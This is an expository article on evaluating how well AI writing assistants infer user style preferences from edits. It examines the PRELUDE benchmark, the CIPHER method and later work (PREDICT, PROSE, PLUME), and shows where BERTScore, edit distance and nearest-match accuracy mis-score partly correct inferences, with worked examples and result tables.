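# Measuring how well models infer a user's preferences from examples

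## What is inferred, and what a score has to measure

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from examples of what they do. A writing assistant might receive a few dozen emails that a user has corrected and infer that the user likes short messages with no formal closing. Nobody has told the assistant this, and the user may never have put it into words. If the inference is right, the user will have less to correct in the next draft.

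Each example is a demonstration, such as a text the user wrote, an edit they made or an option they chose. The system has no access to the true preference, which drives the user's behaviour, so it has to infer the preference from the demonstrations. It usually produces a preference description, which puts the inferred preference into words ("brief, with bullet points"). Some systems instead produce a reward function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to whatever the user likes better.

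Most preferences have several parts, or components. For example, someone can want bullet points, an informal tone and emojis in the same message. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) had their system split every inferred preference into components before checking it against the user's own texts. They reasoned that a compound preference with one wrong part might otherwise be discarded whole, including its useful parts. Scoring has the same problem. If an inference gets three of four components right, a score that allows only "right" or "wrong" will misreport it.

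Scoring an inferred preference requires knowing the true one, and nobody knows a real user's preferences exactly. The writing benchmarks therefore use invented preferences. A language model, called the proxy user, plays a user with a given preference and writes or edits accordingly. The system under test gets only the resulting demonstrations.

### PRELUDE

Several later benchmarks and studies build on PRELUDE (PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits), which Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. PRELUDE has two tasks. In one, the system summarises documents from five sources: news articles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia pages, scientific abstracts and movie reviews. In the other, it writes emails based on notes from four sources, including accounts of personal problems and peer reviews of papers.

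The user has a separate true preference for each document source. For Wikipedia pages it is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". For news articles it is "targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive". An email about a personal problem should be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. The system never learns which source a document came from, so it has to infer both the user's preferences and which one applies to the current document.

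A run lasts 200 rounds, with the sources mixed in equal numbers. In round $t$ the system writes a draft $y_t$, the proxy user returns a revised text $y'_t$, and the system incurs a cost

$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The headline result is the sum of $c_t$ over all 200 rounds. There is no separate test phase, so the clumsy early rounds count as much as the late ones.

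The proxy user is GPT-4 with two prompts. The first shows it the source text and the draft and asks whether the draft is good for someone who wants the specified style. If GPT-4 answers yes, the draft stands and the edit cost is zero. If it answers no, the second prompt asks it to revise the draft to fit the true preference. Gao and colleagues added the yes/no step because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit straight away, even in drafts that already satisfied the preference. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found GPT-4o similarly prone to unnecessary edits when they left this step out of a simplified PRELUDE. They also ran the task with 30 people and found that the simulated user's style was more extreme and more consistent than the participants', which makes it easier to infer.

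Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object that the yes/no step can accept both a draft that follows 65 percent of the preference and a draft that follows all of it. Neither draft is then penalized, so the system has no incentive to improve on the weaker one.

Raw edit costs are hard to interpret alone, so PRELUDE supplies two comparison systems. The oracle receives the true preference at the start of every round, so its cost is roughly the lowest that perfect inference could achieve with the same writing model. The no-preference baseline neither receives nor learns the preference. On summaries, the baseline's total cost was 48,269 and the oracle's was 6,573; on emails, the figures were 31,103 and 1,851. Knowing the preference therefore greatly reduces edit cost, which is the first thing a benchmark of this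 kind has to establish. The oracle's summaries still needed about 33 tokens of editing each. Gao and colleagues note that the writing model may fail to follow a correct description of the preference, and that the user's edits may not be consistent with it.

The paper's own method, CIPHER, works between these two extremes. After each round with a substantial edit, it shows a language model the draft and the revision and asks for a short phrase describing the user's general taste in style and formatting. It stores the phrase with a vector representing the document. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER stores the phrase it had just used, since that one evidently worked. For a new document, it retrieves the phrases attached to the one or five most similar past documents. If it retrieves five, it has the model condense them into a single phrase. CIPHER then adds the phrase to the prompt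 for the next draft. The best versions cut the no-preference cost by 31 percent on summaries and 73 percent on emails.

### The description and the text it produces

Description quality is how close the inferred preference is to the true one. Output quality is how well the system's text satisfies the true preference. PRELUDE's edit cost measures output quality, and a separate test of descriptions checks whether the inferred phrase resembles the correct preference set more than any other in the benchmark. The two qualities often don't rise and fall together.

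A good description can still lead to a poor text if the writing model can't act on it. "Skillful foreshadowing", one of PRELUDE's components for paper abstracts, is a plausible example. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues single it out as too unclear to have much effect on a summary.

The opposite case, good text from a poor description or from none, has more causes. Sometimes the model would have written that way anyway. PRELUDE's users want some emails to be "clear", and language models tend to write clearly by default. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues graded PRELUDE emails from -2 to +2 on how well they showed each component of the user's true preference, the no-preference baseline scored 0.86 and the oracle scored 1.57. In other cases there is no description to grade. In-context learning, for example, pastes the user's earlier texts into the prompt and asks for more in the same style. On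 PLUME, which the same researchers built to replace PRELUDE, it averaged 1.37 on the same scale, while their description-based method, PROSE, averaged 1.07.

Two systems with equally good descriptions can also get very different scores for their writing. On PLUME, the version of CIPHER that retrieves five phrases and PROSE averaged 1.46 and 1.49 out of 4 for how similar their descriptions were to the true ones, but their output scores were 0.09 and 1.07. A language model assigned all of these scores, so grading may account for some of the gap in output scores, but the gap seems too large to come from grading alone.

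When CIPHER works on emails, its retrieval step is supposed to find past emails of the same kind as the current one. The version with the lowest edit cost did this 26.57 percent of the time. A random pick would be right 25 percent of the time, because there are four kinds in equal numbers. So about three in four of the phrases CIPHER drew on came from emails of another kind, yet the edit cost still fell by 73 percent. The most likely reason is that PRELUDE's email preferences overlap so much that a description taken from the wrong kind of email still mostly fits. The edit cost alone doesn't show that CIPHER was mostly retrieving the wrong kind of email.

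### Why one demonstration fits several preferences

Even a flawless reasoner would sometimes infer the wrong preference, because the demonstrations can fit more than one. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has small classes, has a liberal arts focus, and comes earlier in the alphabet. The choice fits all three reasons equally well, and people dismiss the third only because they already know what students tend to care about.

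The *PREDICT* paper deliberately builds this kind of ambiguity into a small game. A user crosses a five-by-five grid, collecting objects with a shape or colour they like and avoiding those they dislike. They also collect objects they are indifferent to that lie on the shortest path. The inferring model gets the walk as text that doesn't reveal the shortest path, so an object collected in passing looks the same as one the user wanted.

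Edits can be ambiguous too. They don't show which preference components the draft already satisfied. A user may also correct only some of what they dislike. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates a "weak user" who picks a few components at random each time, such as "second person narrative" and "brief", and ignores the rest. Edited text can also keep features of the draft that the user wouldn't have chosen. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a language model play a user who wants texts for young children, and gave it a summary about hot dogs laid out as questions and answers. The model made the language childlike but kept the layout, which it didn't use when asked to write the summary from scratch. Anyone who saw only the edited version could reasonably conclude that this user likes questions and answers. PLUME's proxy user therefore writes its own text each time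 instead of editing the system's.

More data helps with some of this, but not all, and there are proofs of this for reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case, a reward that is the same for every action, which makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any demonstration. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can remain possible even with infinite data, and that this does no harm as long as they all lead to the same result in the application at hand. Likewise, an inferred description can differ from the assigned one and be just as well supported by the demonstrations, in which case a low description score is due more to bad luck than to bad inference.

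### Ways of being partly right

Gao and colleagues manually examined CIPHER's failures on summaries, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues listed the components PROSE inferred beside the true ones. Together, the two analyses include real examples of most of the ways an inference can be partly right.

- A component is missing. For Reddit posts the true preference is "second person narrative, brief, show emotions, invoke personal reflection, immersive". By round 102 CIPHER had the second-person narrative and a direct, personal tone. Brevity was gone, along with most of the rest.
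- A wrong component turns up beside the right ones. For movie reviews the user wants "question answering style, direct, concise", and CIPHER's description in round 199 was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". Nobody had asked for whimsy.
- The idea is right but too general. When the retrieved phrases included both "second-person narrative" and plain "narrative", CIPHER often condensed them to a phrase without the second person. Its prompts may encourage this, since they ask for a short phrase and only for preferences that are "widely used".
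- The preference is right for another context. CIPHER sometimes treated a Wikipedia page on a film-related topic as if it were a movie review. A user who wants bullet points for Wikipedia then risks getting questions and answers, which they do like, elsewhere.
- The words differ and the effect is the same. PROSE inferred "Use ampersands for conjunctions" where the true component was to use ampersands instead of "and". This is a full success, and a score ought to treat it as one.

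A score for description quality should give that last case the maximum and the other four less, but still more than a description unrelated to the user. It should also drop further when two components are missing than when one is. An output score, by contrast, should drop only as much as a missing or over-general component makes the text worse.

The cases are not always easy to tell apart, even for a person comparing both descriptions. PROSE expressed "write in the style of a tweet" as several smaller components, including emojis, hashtags and informal, playful language. That could count as a paraphrase, or as a partial list that leaves out the main idea. Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER most often missed "brief" and "short sentences", although it did produce words such as "concise". If "concise" means the same as "brief", a good part of those misses should not count as errors.

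## Text similarity: what BERTScore and edit distance register

PRELUDE uses two formulas to compare texts. BERTScore measures how similar an inferred preference description is to the true one, and edit distance measures how far the system's text is from the user's. Whether "concise" counts as a match for "brief" depends on the formula. Neither formula is specific to preferences. Vladimir Levenshtein devised edit distance in the 1960s for error-correcting codes, and BERTScore comes from research on machine translation and image captions.

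### How BERTScore works

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In their example, two older metrics that mainly count shared words rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

BERTScore starts by running both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The formula then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens may share a partner. Let $c_{kl}$ be the cosine between token $k$ of the true description, which has $K$ tokens, and token $l$ of the inferred one, which has $L$. Then

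$$R = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{l}\, c_{kl}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_{k}\, c_{kl}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Recall, $R$, measures how well the inferred description covers the words of the true one, so a missing component lowers it. Precision, $P$, measures how well the true description covers the words of the inferred one, so an invented component lowers it. $F_1$ combines the two and is the score Zhang and colleagues recommend.

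Suppose the true preference is "brief, with bullet points" and the system infers only "with bullet points". In this invented example, the three shared words each match at 0.95, and the best match for "brief" is 0.60. Precision is then 0.95, recall is (3 × 0.95 + 0.60)/4 = 0.86, and $F_1$ is 0.90, even though the system inferred only one of the preference's two components.

Real scores also bunch together, because even unrelated sentences contain tokens with fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They paired random sentences from a large collection of web text, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score as a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

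$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

Identical texts still score 1, and a pair no more alike than two random sentences scores about 0. With $b$ at 0.85, the 0.90 in the example becomes 0.36. Rescaling doesn't change which of two descriptions ranks higher.

Rescaling allows negative scores. In the PREDICT paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report −0.50 for an empty description on PLUME, which corresponds to a raw score below the baseline $b$ by half the distance between $b$ and 1. On PRELUDE's preferences, an empty description gets −0.43 for summaries and −0.40 for emails. The paper doesn't explain these values. Rescaling would account for the minus sign, but the size of the scores must depend on how the software handles an empty text, since the precision formula would divide by zero.

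Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A perfect copy of the true preference scores 1, and the best descriptions in that paper averaged 0.29 on PLUME summaries and 0.24 on emails. The formula doesn't tie any score below 1 to a particular share of a preference's components, so these averages don't show that the system found about a quarter of each preference.

### How edit distance works

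Edit distance needs no language model. Turning "use a formal tone" into "use an informal tone" takes two substitutions, "an" for "a" and "informal" for "formal", so the distance in words is 2. Turning it into "write formally" takes two substitutions and two deletions, so the distance is 4. By this measure, the opposite instruction is closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

Edit distance also depends on the unit counted. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) compares two sentences with "The cat sat on a mat" and notes that measures of shared wording typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug". The edit distances are 2 and 6 when counted in letters, but both are 2 when counted in whole words. PRELUDE counts tokens, which are somewhere between letters and words in size.

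PRELUDE uses edit distance only to compare drafts with their revisions, and Gao and colleagues treat it as the effort the user spent on editing. Changing three words takes less effort than rewriting a page, whatever the words mean.

Edit distance doesn't track how many components of the user's preferences a draft got wrong. Adding missing bullet points may take only a few symbols. Changing the same draft to the second person means altering words throughout, and moving a paragraph means deleting all its tokens and reinserting them elsewhere. A benchmark that adds up edit distances therefore gives the most weight to the components that take the most edits to fix.

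### Two haikus and a sentence

Edit distance no longer counts the user's edits when the user writes a separate text instead of editing the draft, as in PLUME. An appendix to the PREDICT paper illustrates this with three summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave GPT-4o the preference "use a haiku" for texts A and B, with identical prompts, and "use a single short sentence" for text C.

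Text A reads "A sausage in bun, / Toppings vary near and far, / Hot dog, rich in roots." Text B, a haiku about grilled or steamed sausage, ends with "Street food's warm embrace". Text C begins "A hot dog is a sausage in a bun" and then lists toppings.

| Pair | Edit distance | Normalized for length | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both haikus) | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| A and C (haiku and sentence) | 16 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
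| B and C (haiku and sentence) | 17 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

By edit distance, text A is closer to the plain sentence, C, than to the other haiku, simply because A and C both contain "A", "sausage", "in" and "bun" in that order. The gap is only one token, so another pair of haikus might well have reversed the result. It matters more that all three distances are nearly the same. The normalized figures imply texts of about 20 tokens, so roughly four in five tokens have to change even between two texts that follow the same instruction. Normalizing for length widens the gap in favor of the plain sentence.

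BERTScore is highest for the two haikus, A and B, but only 0.07 higher than for A and the plain sentence, C. A and B follow the haiku instruction equally well, yet their similarities to C differ by more than that, 0.10. A language model that graded each text against "use a haiku" gave A and B the top grade and C the bottom one.

### Different words, same effect

The same paper gives "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of tweet" as preferences that read differently but can lead to similar texts. The full version of the second, "write in the style of a tweet", is one of PLUME's true components and shares no words with the first. But it shares six of its seven words with another PLUME component, "write in the style of a podcast", which describes a very different text.

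BERTScore should do better here than a count of shared words, because "hashtags" and "tweet" tend to occur in similar contexts. But it also has to match "write", "in", "the", "style", "of" and "a" to words in the other text, and by default each of these counts as much as "tweet". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more.

The results for PREDICT suggest that the form of a description can change its BERTScore substantially. One variant kept each inferred preference as a compound phrase, while the full system split it into components. On PLUME summaries, the compound descriptions had a BERTScore of 0.15 and the split ones 0.27. The texts generated from them were about equally good, scoring 0.81 and 0.78 on the scale from −2 to +2. The pattern was the same for emails, where the descriptions scored 0.13 and 0.23 and the texts 1.09 and 1.10.

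PLUME's true preferences are lists of short commands such as "include a simile", and PREDICT's prompt asks for preferences "in the imperative form", so a list of short commands may score higher partly because it has the same form as the true preferences. It's also possible that the compound descriptions left more out and the writing model compensated. BERTScore can't distinguish these explanations, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues relied mainly on scores for the generated texts. In the later PROSE paper, they graded descriptions with a language model instead of BERTScore.

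### Opposites and negations

A description that gets a preference backwards should score worse than one that leaves it out. The BERTScore formula gives no assurance of this. Suppose an inferred description matches all $n$ tokens of the true one perfectly, and then someone adds the word "not", whose best match has similarity $m$. Recall stays at 1, and precision falls by

$$1 - \frac{n + m}{n + 1} = \frac{1 - m}{n + 1}.$$

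With 20 tokens and $m = 0.6$, the fall is 0.02. This calculation leaves out how far "not" also shifts the vectors of the words around it, which has to be measured experimentally.

Most of the experiments suggest that negation changes the score only slightly. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several tests that include BERTScore and report that most of the metrics in them have trouble detecting negation. They also tested MPNet, a language model that produces one vector for a whole sentence, on translations with deliberate errors. Its sensitivity was 0.98 when an unrelated sentence replaced the translation, 0.14 for an added or removed negation, 0.07 for an antonym and 0.04 for a removed noun. MPNet was therefore weakly sensitive to most small changes, and negation had one of the larger effects among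 them.

The same model does badly at ranking a longer paraphrase above a sentence that reverses the meaning with a small change. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared two sentences with "Global warming is real". The model gave "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81 and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" 0.78. After they trained it on negated and hedged sentences, the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. Training can therefore fix this weakness at least partly, but BERTScore normally runs on a general-purpose model without such training.

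Reversing a statement in a long text can have little effect on the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about research grants that is more than forty words long. Negating the sentence gave a similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing "may be available" to "may very well be available". This is only one example, but a preference description with five or six components is also long, and a single word can reverse one of them.

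In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate the problem because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing nearly everything. In Frias's examples, a natural reversal shared about 72 percent of its vocabulary with the original and a full paraphrase about 6 percent. A test built from such pairs can't separate the effect of meaning from that of shared wording. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model setup and task that Frias tested this way, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than any paraphrase did.

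Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is chance. When the overlap was about 72 percent, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90. The weakest setups stayed near chance. Each condition had only ten pairs, so the exact figures could easily change, but the best models evidently represent some of the difference between an instruction and its opposite.

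Inferred preferences probably include both kinds of case. Even when a model infers the right tone, its description will often share few words with the true one, and similarity scores did worst in that setting. But style instructions also use stock phrases, so a model might plausibly write either "use a formal tone" or "use an informal tone", which have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings.

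Two studies from other fields found problems with negation that also matter for preferences. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examined text vectors from models that link sounds with language. In one model, two descriptions that mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones had a similarity of 0.90. The equivalent for a writing assistant would be confusing "emojis but no hashtags" with "hashtags but no emojis". *PSF-Med* (2026) found the opposite error when it reworded medical questions without changing their meaning. The rewordings that used negation ended up farthest from the originals. Similarly, "avoid long sentences" might lose points against "use short sentences".

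Most of these figures come from models that give each sentence a single vector. BERTScore compares sentences token by token, so the figures don't apply to it directly. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on a related problem, sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Its AUROC for telling paraphrases from other pairs was 0.761 on ordinary question pairs and 0.685 on swapped-word pairs. BLEU, a standard measure of shared phrases, dropped from 0.707 to 0.527, barely better than guessing.

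### Length, detail and numbers

BERTScore averages over tokens, so a component of a preference counts for more if it takes more words to state. One of PLUME's users has the components "include a simile" (three words) and "write in the style of a children's book" (eight words). Leaving out the second will usually lower recall more, although both are among four equal components in the benchmark.

Extra detail lowers precision. When a system describes a tweet style as a list of features, as PROSE did, many of the words have no close match in the true preference, even if the list is a fair paraphrase. A harmful addition, such as whimsy the user never wanted, lowers precision in the same way.

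The choice between precision and recall can greatly change how well scores match human judgement. Zhang and colleagues scored image captions from 12 systems and compared the scores with people's ratings of caption quality. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the human ratings, precision had −0.105, and $F_1$ had 0.322. People evidently cared much more about what a caption left out than about what it added. The same weights may not suit preference descriptions, where an invented instruction can spoil a text, but $F_1$ isn't neutral either, because it weights precision and recall equally.

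BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) changed figures in financial sentences and checked whether BERTScore rated the version with the closest number above the one with the farthest. It did so about 92 percent of the time for random changes and 83 percent for rule-based changes. BERTScore failed almost completely at comparisons across different sentences, where a 2 percent deviation in one didn't get a similar score to a 2 percent deviation in another. If a user wants three bullet points, BERTScore would probably rank "four" above "twelve" more often than not, but the size of the penalty would be a poor measure of the size of the error.

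### Why use them at all

Both metrics take little compute. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 sentence pairs a second with BERTScore on one graphics card. At that speed, comparing each description from a 200-round PRELUDE run with its true preference would take about a second. Edit distance needs no model. Neither metric requires a grading prompt or a commercial model whose judgements might change after an update.

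Anyone with the same texts and settings can reproduce these scores. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, point out that sentence similarity depends on the language model, the layer the vectors come from, how they are combined and the normalization. A BERTScore of 0.27 from one setup therefore can't be compared with 0.27 from another.

BERTScore also agrees fairly well with human judgments of translation, the task it came from. For individual translations from Czech to English, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.404, against 0.233 for BLEU. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for each translation system and compared whole systems, the correlation was 0.990. The two levels used different kinds of correlation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but averaging probably cancels much of the error in single scores. A metric that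 gives one preference description the wrong score might therefore still rank two inference systems correctly.

Averaging helps only if the errors are random. If one system always writes lists of short commands and another writes compound phrases, averaging over a thousand descriptions won't remove the difference in form. The formulas show how such a bias can arise, and the hot-dog texts show that edit distance can rank descriptions in the wrong order. Measuring how often either happens in a benchmark, and how much it shifts the scores, requires descriptions whose correct and incorrect parts were set in advance.

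## Accuracy by nearest match, and why it gives no partial credit

A single BERTScore is hard to interpret, and PRELUDE's results don't include any. The benchmark uses BERTScore only to find which of its preference sets an inferred description most resembles. Gao and colleagues define accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\Big\{d_t = \arg\max_{d \in \mathcal{S}} \text{BERTScore}\big(f_t, F(d)\big)\Big\}.$$

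Here $f_t$ is the description the system used for its draft in round $t$, and $d_t$ is the source of that round's document. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the document sources in the task, and $F(d)$ is the user's true preference set for source $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false. A round therefore scores 1 only when the true set for $d_t$ has the highest BERTScore of all the sets. Nearest-match accuracy is the share of the 200 rounds that score 1.

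A system that uses the same description for every document gets 20 percent on summaries and 25 percent on emails, whatever its wording. The description is always nearest to the same set, one of five for summaries or one of four for emails, and each source supplies an equal number of documents. Repeating "clear and concise" in every round therefore gains nothing, even though it resembles several of PRELUDE's sets. To score reliably above chance, a system needs descriptions that vary with the kind of document and tend to shift toward the correct set.

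Gao and colleagues use edit cost as their main measure. They take the accuracy results to mean that CIPHER's descriptions are closer to the right preference than to those of other sources. That is useful to know, and they don't claim much more for accuracy. Comparing sets also avoids BERTScore's arbitrary scale, since rescaling the scores doesn't change which set is nearest.

However, the formula counts a round the same whether the true set wins by a wide or narrow margin, and whether the description contains all or a small part of the true preference.

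### A worked example

For Wikipedia pages, PRELUDE's user wants "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The table compares four possible descriptions with PRELUDE's preference sets for all five summary sources. The similarity values are invented.

| Inferred description | Wikipedia (true) | Reddit | Movie reviews | News | Paper abstracts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |
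| "bullet points" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
| "clear subheadings" | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1 |
| "brief narrative" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

"Bullet points" covers one of the three components and scores 1, the same as the complete set. "Clear subheadings" covers none, but it also scores 1 because the other sets are even less similar to it. "Brief narrative" covers one component, as "bullet points" does, but it scores 0 because it is closer to Reddit's set, which begins "second person narrative, brief" and so matches both words.

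The scores also depend on which other sets the benchmark includes, even if the user's preference for Wikipedia pages and the system's description of it stay the same. Suppose the benchmark added meeting notes as a source, with the preference "bullet points, detailed". "Bullet points" might then have a similarity of 0.65 with the new set, and its score would drop to 0. If the benchmark removed Reddit posts instead, "brief narrative" would score 1, because 0.35 would be the highest value left in its row.

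Averaging over 200 rounds doesn't give partial credit either. A system that found only one distinctive component for each source could reach an accuracy of 1.0. An accuracy of 0.5 could come from either complete descriptions or fragments in half the rounds. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object in the PREDICT paper that the measure doesn't distinguish partly correct preferences from perfectly correct ones, because it depends only on which BERTScore is highest.

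The lack of partial credit matters because partial descriptions were common. When Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's failures on summaries, the most frequent kind was a poor inference from a single edit, often one they called "not totally wrong but insufficient". This kind of failure was most common for news articles and Reddit posts, which, along with paper abstracts, have the longest preference sets. In round 192, CIPHER described the preferences for a news article as "Simplified and playful storytelling language". That leaves out short sentences, interactivity and a positive tone, but it is probably still nearest to the news set and so counts as fully correct. In round 14, its description for a Reddit post was "Concise and coherent storytelling". "Concise" is a fair match for "brief" in the Reddit set, but the exact word "storytelling" appears in the news set, so this description may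 well have counted as wrong.

Sometimes the demonstration lacks the distinctive component. The "weak user" in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* edits for only a few components at a time. If such a user only shortened a draft, "brief" would be a reasonable inference, but both the Wikipedia and Reddit sets contain it. Nearest-match accuracy would then depend on the rest of the wording in the two sets.

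### PRELUDE's results

Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with three other methods that produce descriptions. Explore-then-exploit writes five drafts without learning anything, infers one description from the user's edits to them, and keeps it for the rest of the run. Continual inference also uses one description for all sources, but infers it again each round from all past edits. The chain-of-thought method retrieves five past edits of similar documents, then describes the preference and writes the new text in one step.

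The number in each CIPHER version's name is how many past phrases the system retrieves. BERT or MPNET is the language model that turns documents into vectors for retrieval. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: accuracy | Emails: edit cost | Emails: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6,573 | 1.000 | 1,851 | 1.000 |
| No-preference baseline | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
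| Explore-then-exploit | 65,218 | 0.218 | 24,562 | 0.263 |
| Continual inference | 57,915 | 0.233 | 26,852 | 0.243 |
| Chain-of-thought, MPNET | 40,747 | 0.230 | 24,292 | 0.300 |
| Chain-of-thought, BERT | 41,088 | 0.230 | 24,301 | 0.263 |
| CIPHER-1-MPNET | 33,926 | 0.520 | 10,781 | 0.435 |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 32,974 | 0.478 | 10,058 | 0.467 |
| CIPHER-1-BERT | 37,637 | 0.565 | 12,634 | 0.487 |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 35,811 | 0.478 | 8,391 | 0.363 |

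Every version of CIPHER does better than the other learning methods in the table, on both measures and both tasks. The two methods that use one description for all sources score close to chance, as expected.

However, accuracy doesn't measure how harmful a wrong description is. On summaries, continual inference and the chain-of-thought methods have almost the same accuracy, 0.233 and 0.230, but continual inference made the user edit 20 percent more than the no-preference baseline did, while the MPNET version of chain-of-thought cut editing by 16 percent. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single description can push the model so strongly towards one style that the user has to undo more when the style is wrong.

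On both tasks, the most accurate of the four CIPHER versions also had the highest edit cost. On summaries, CIPHER-1-BERT had the best accuracy, 0.565, but its edit cost was 14 percent higher than that of CIPHER-5-MPNET, whose accuracy was 0.478. On emails, CIPHER-5-BERT had the lowest edit cost, 8,391, and the lowest accuracy, 0.363.

With only three runs, some of this could be noise. On emails, the standard deviation of the cost was 4,868 for CIPHER-1-BERT and 3,038 for CIPHER-5-BERT, so the difference of about 4,200 between them is weak evidence. The result on summaries looks somewhat firmer because the standard deviation for CIPHER-5-MPNET was only 195, although it was 3,025 for CIPHER-1-BERT.

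Retrieving five phrases instead of one lowered the edit cost in all four comparisons (two tasks, two retrieval models) but also lowered accuracy in three of them. The way CIPHER condenses the five phrases into one may explain why the two measures diverged. Condensing can drop a stray phrase from the wrong kind of document, which should help the draft. But it also tends to make descriptions more general, and a general description may still guide the writing well enough after losing the one phrase that tied it to its own set.

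### Recognising the document and inferring the preference

PRELUDE's accuracy metric counts a round as correct only if the system identifies the kind of document it has and correctly infers the user's preferences for that kind. If CIPHER mistakes a Wikipedia page about a film for a movie review and uses a perfect description of the user's movie-review preferences, it scores 0, the same as for a description that fits none of the user's preferences.

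Gao and colleagues report separately how often CIPHER retrieved documents from the right source. On summaries, CIPHER-1-MPNET did so in 82 percent of rounds and CIPHER-1-BERT in 72 percent, yet CIPHER-1-BERT had the higher accuracy. CIPHER-1-MPNET's accuracy was 52 percent, so in at least 30 percent of rounds it took a phrase from the right kind of document, but that phrase was nearest to the wrong set. Some of those phrases may have been partly right, like "brief narrative" in the example.

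The email figures are harder to explain. Accuracy ranged from 0.363 to 0.487, although retrieval was right only about 26 percent of the time and phrases picked at random would have an average accuracy of 0.25. CIPHER's retrieval errors may therefore have followed a pattern. For paper reviews, for example, it might often have retrieved phrases from another kind of email that happened to resemble the paper-review set. This is only a guess, because Gao and colleagues don't report which kinds of email CIPHER confused. Whatever the reason, at least 23 percent of CIPHER-1-BERT's email rounds counted as correct even though the phrase came from the wrong kind of email.

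### Reruns with the document source given

In the PREDICT paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues treat recognising the context as a separate problem from inferring preferences. They reran PRELUDE and told every system which source each document came from, then did the same a year later in the PROSE paper. The table gives the results of both reruns, with edit distance averaged per text. The output grade is the language model's −2 to +2 rating of the text. "New method" means PREDICT in 2024 and PROSE in 2025.

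| Task and system | 2024: accuracy | 2024: edit distance | 2024: output grade | 2025: accuracy | 2025: edit distance | 2025: output grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, empty description | 0.25 | 30.50 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 48.12 | 0.86 |
| Emails, CIPHER-1 | 0.07 | 13.61 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 12.06 | 1.04 |
| Emails, CIPHER-5 | 0.07 | 21.88 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 13.34 | 1.09 |
| Emails, new method | 0.04 | 18.93 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 14.05 | 1.10 |
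| Summaries, empty description | 0.20 | 111.50 | −0.89 | 0.20 | 107.80 | −0.74 |
| Summaries, CIPHER-1 | 0.79 | 49.20 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 48.01 | 0.74 |
| Summaries, CIPHER-5 | 0.66 | 45.34 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 33.86 | 0.82 |
| Summaries, new method | 0.73 | 9.21 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 9.30 | 1.18 |

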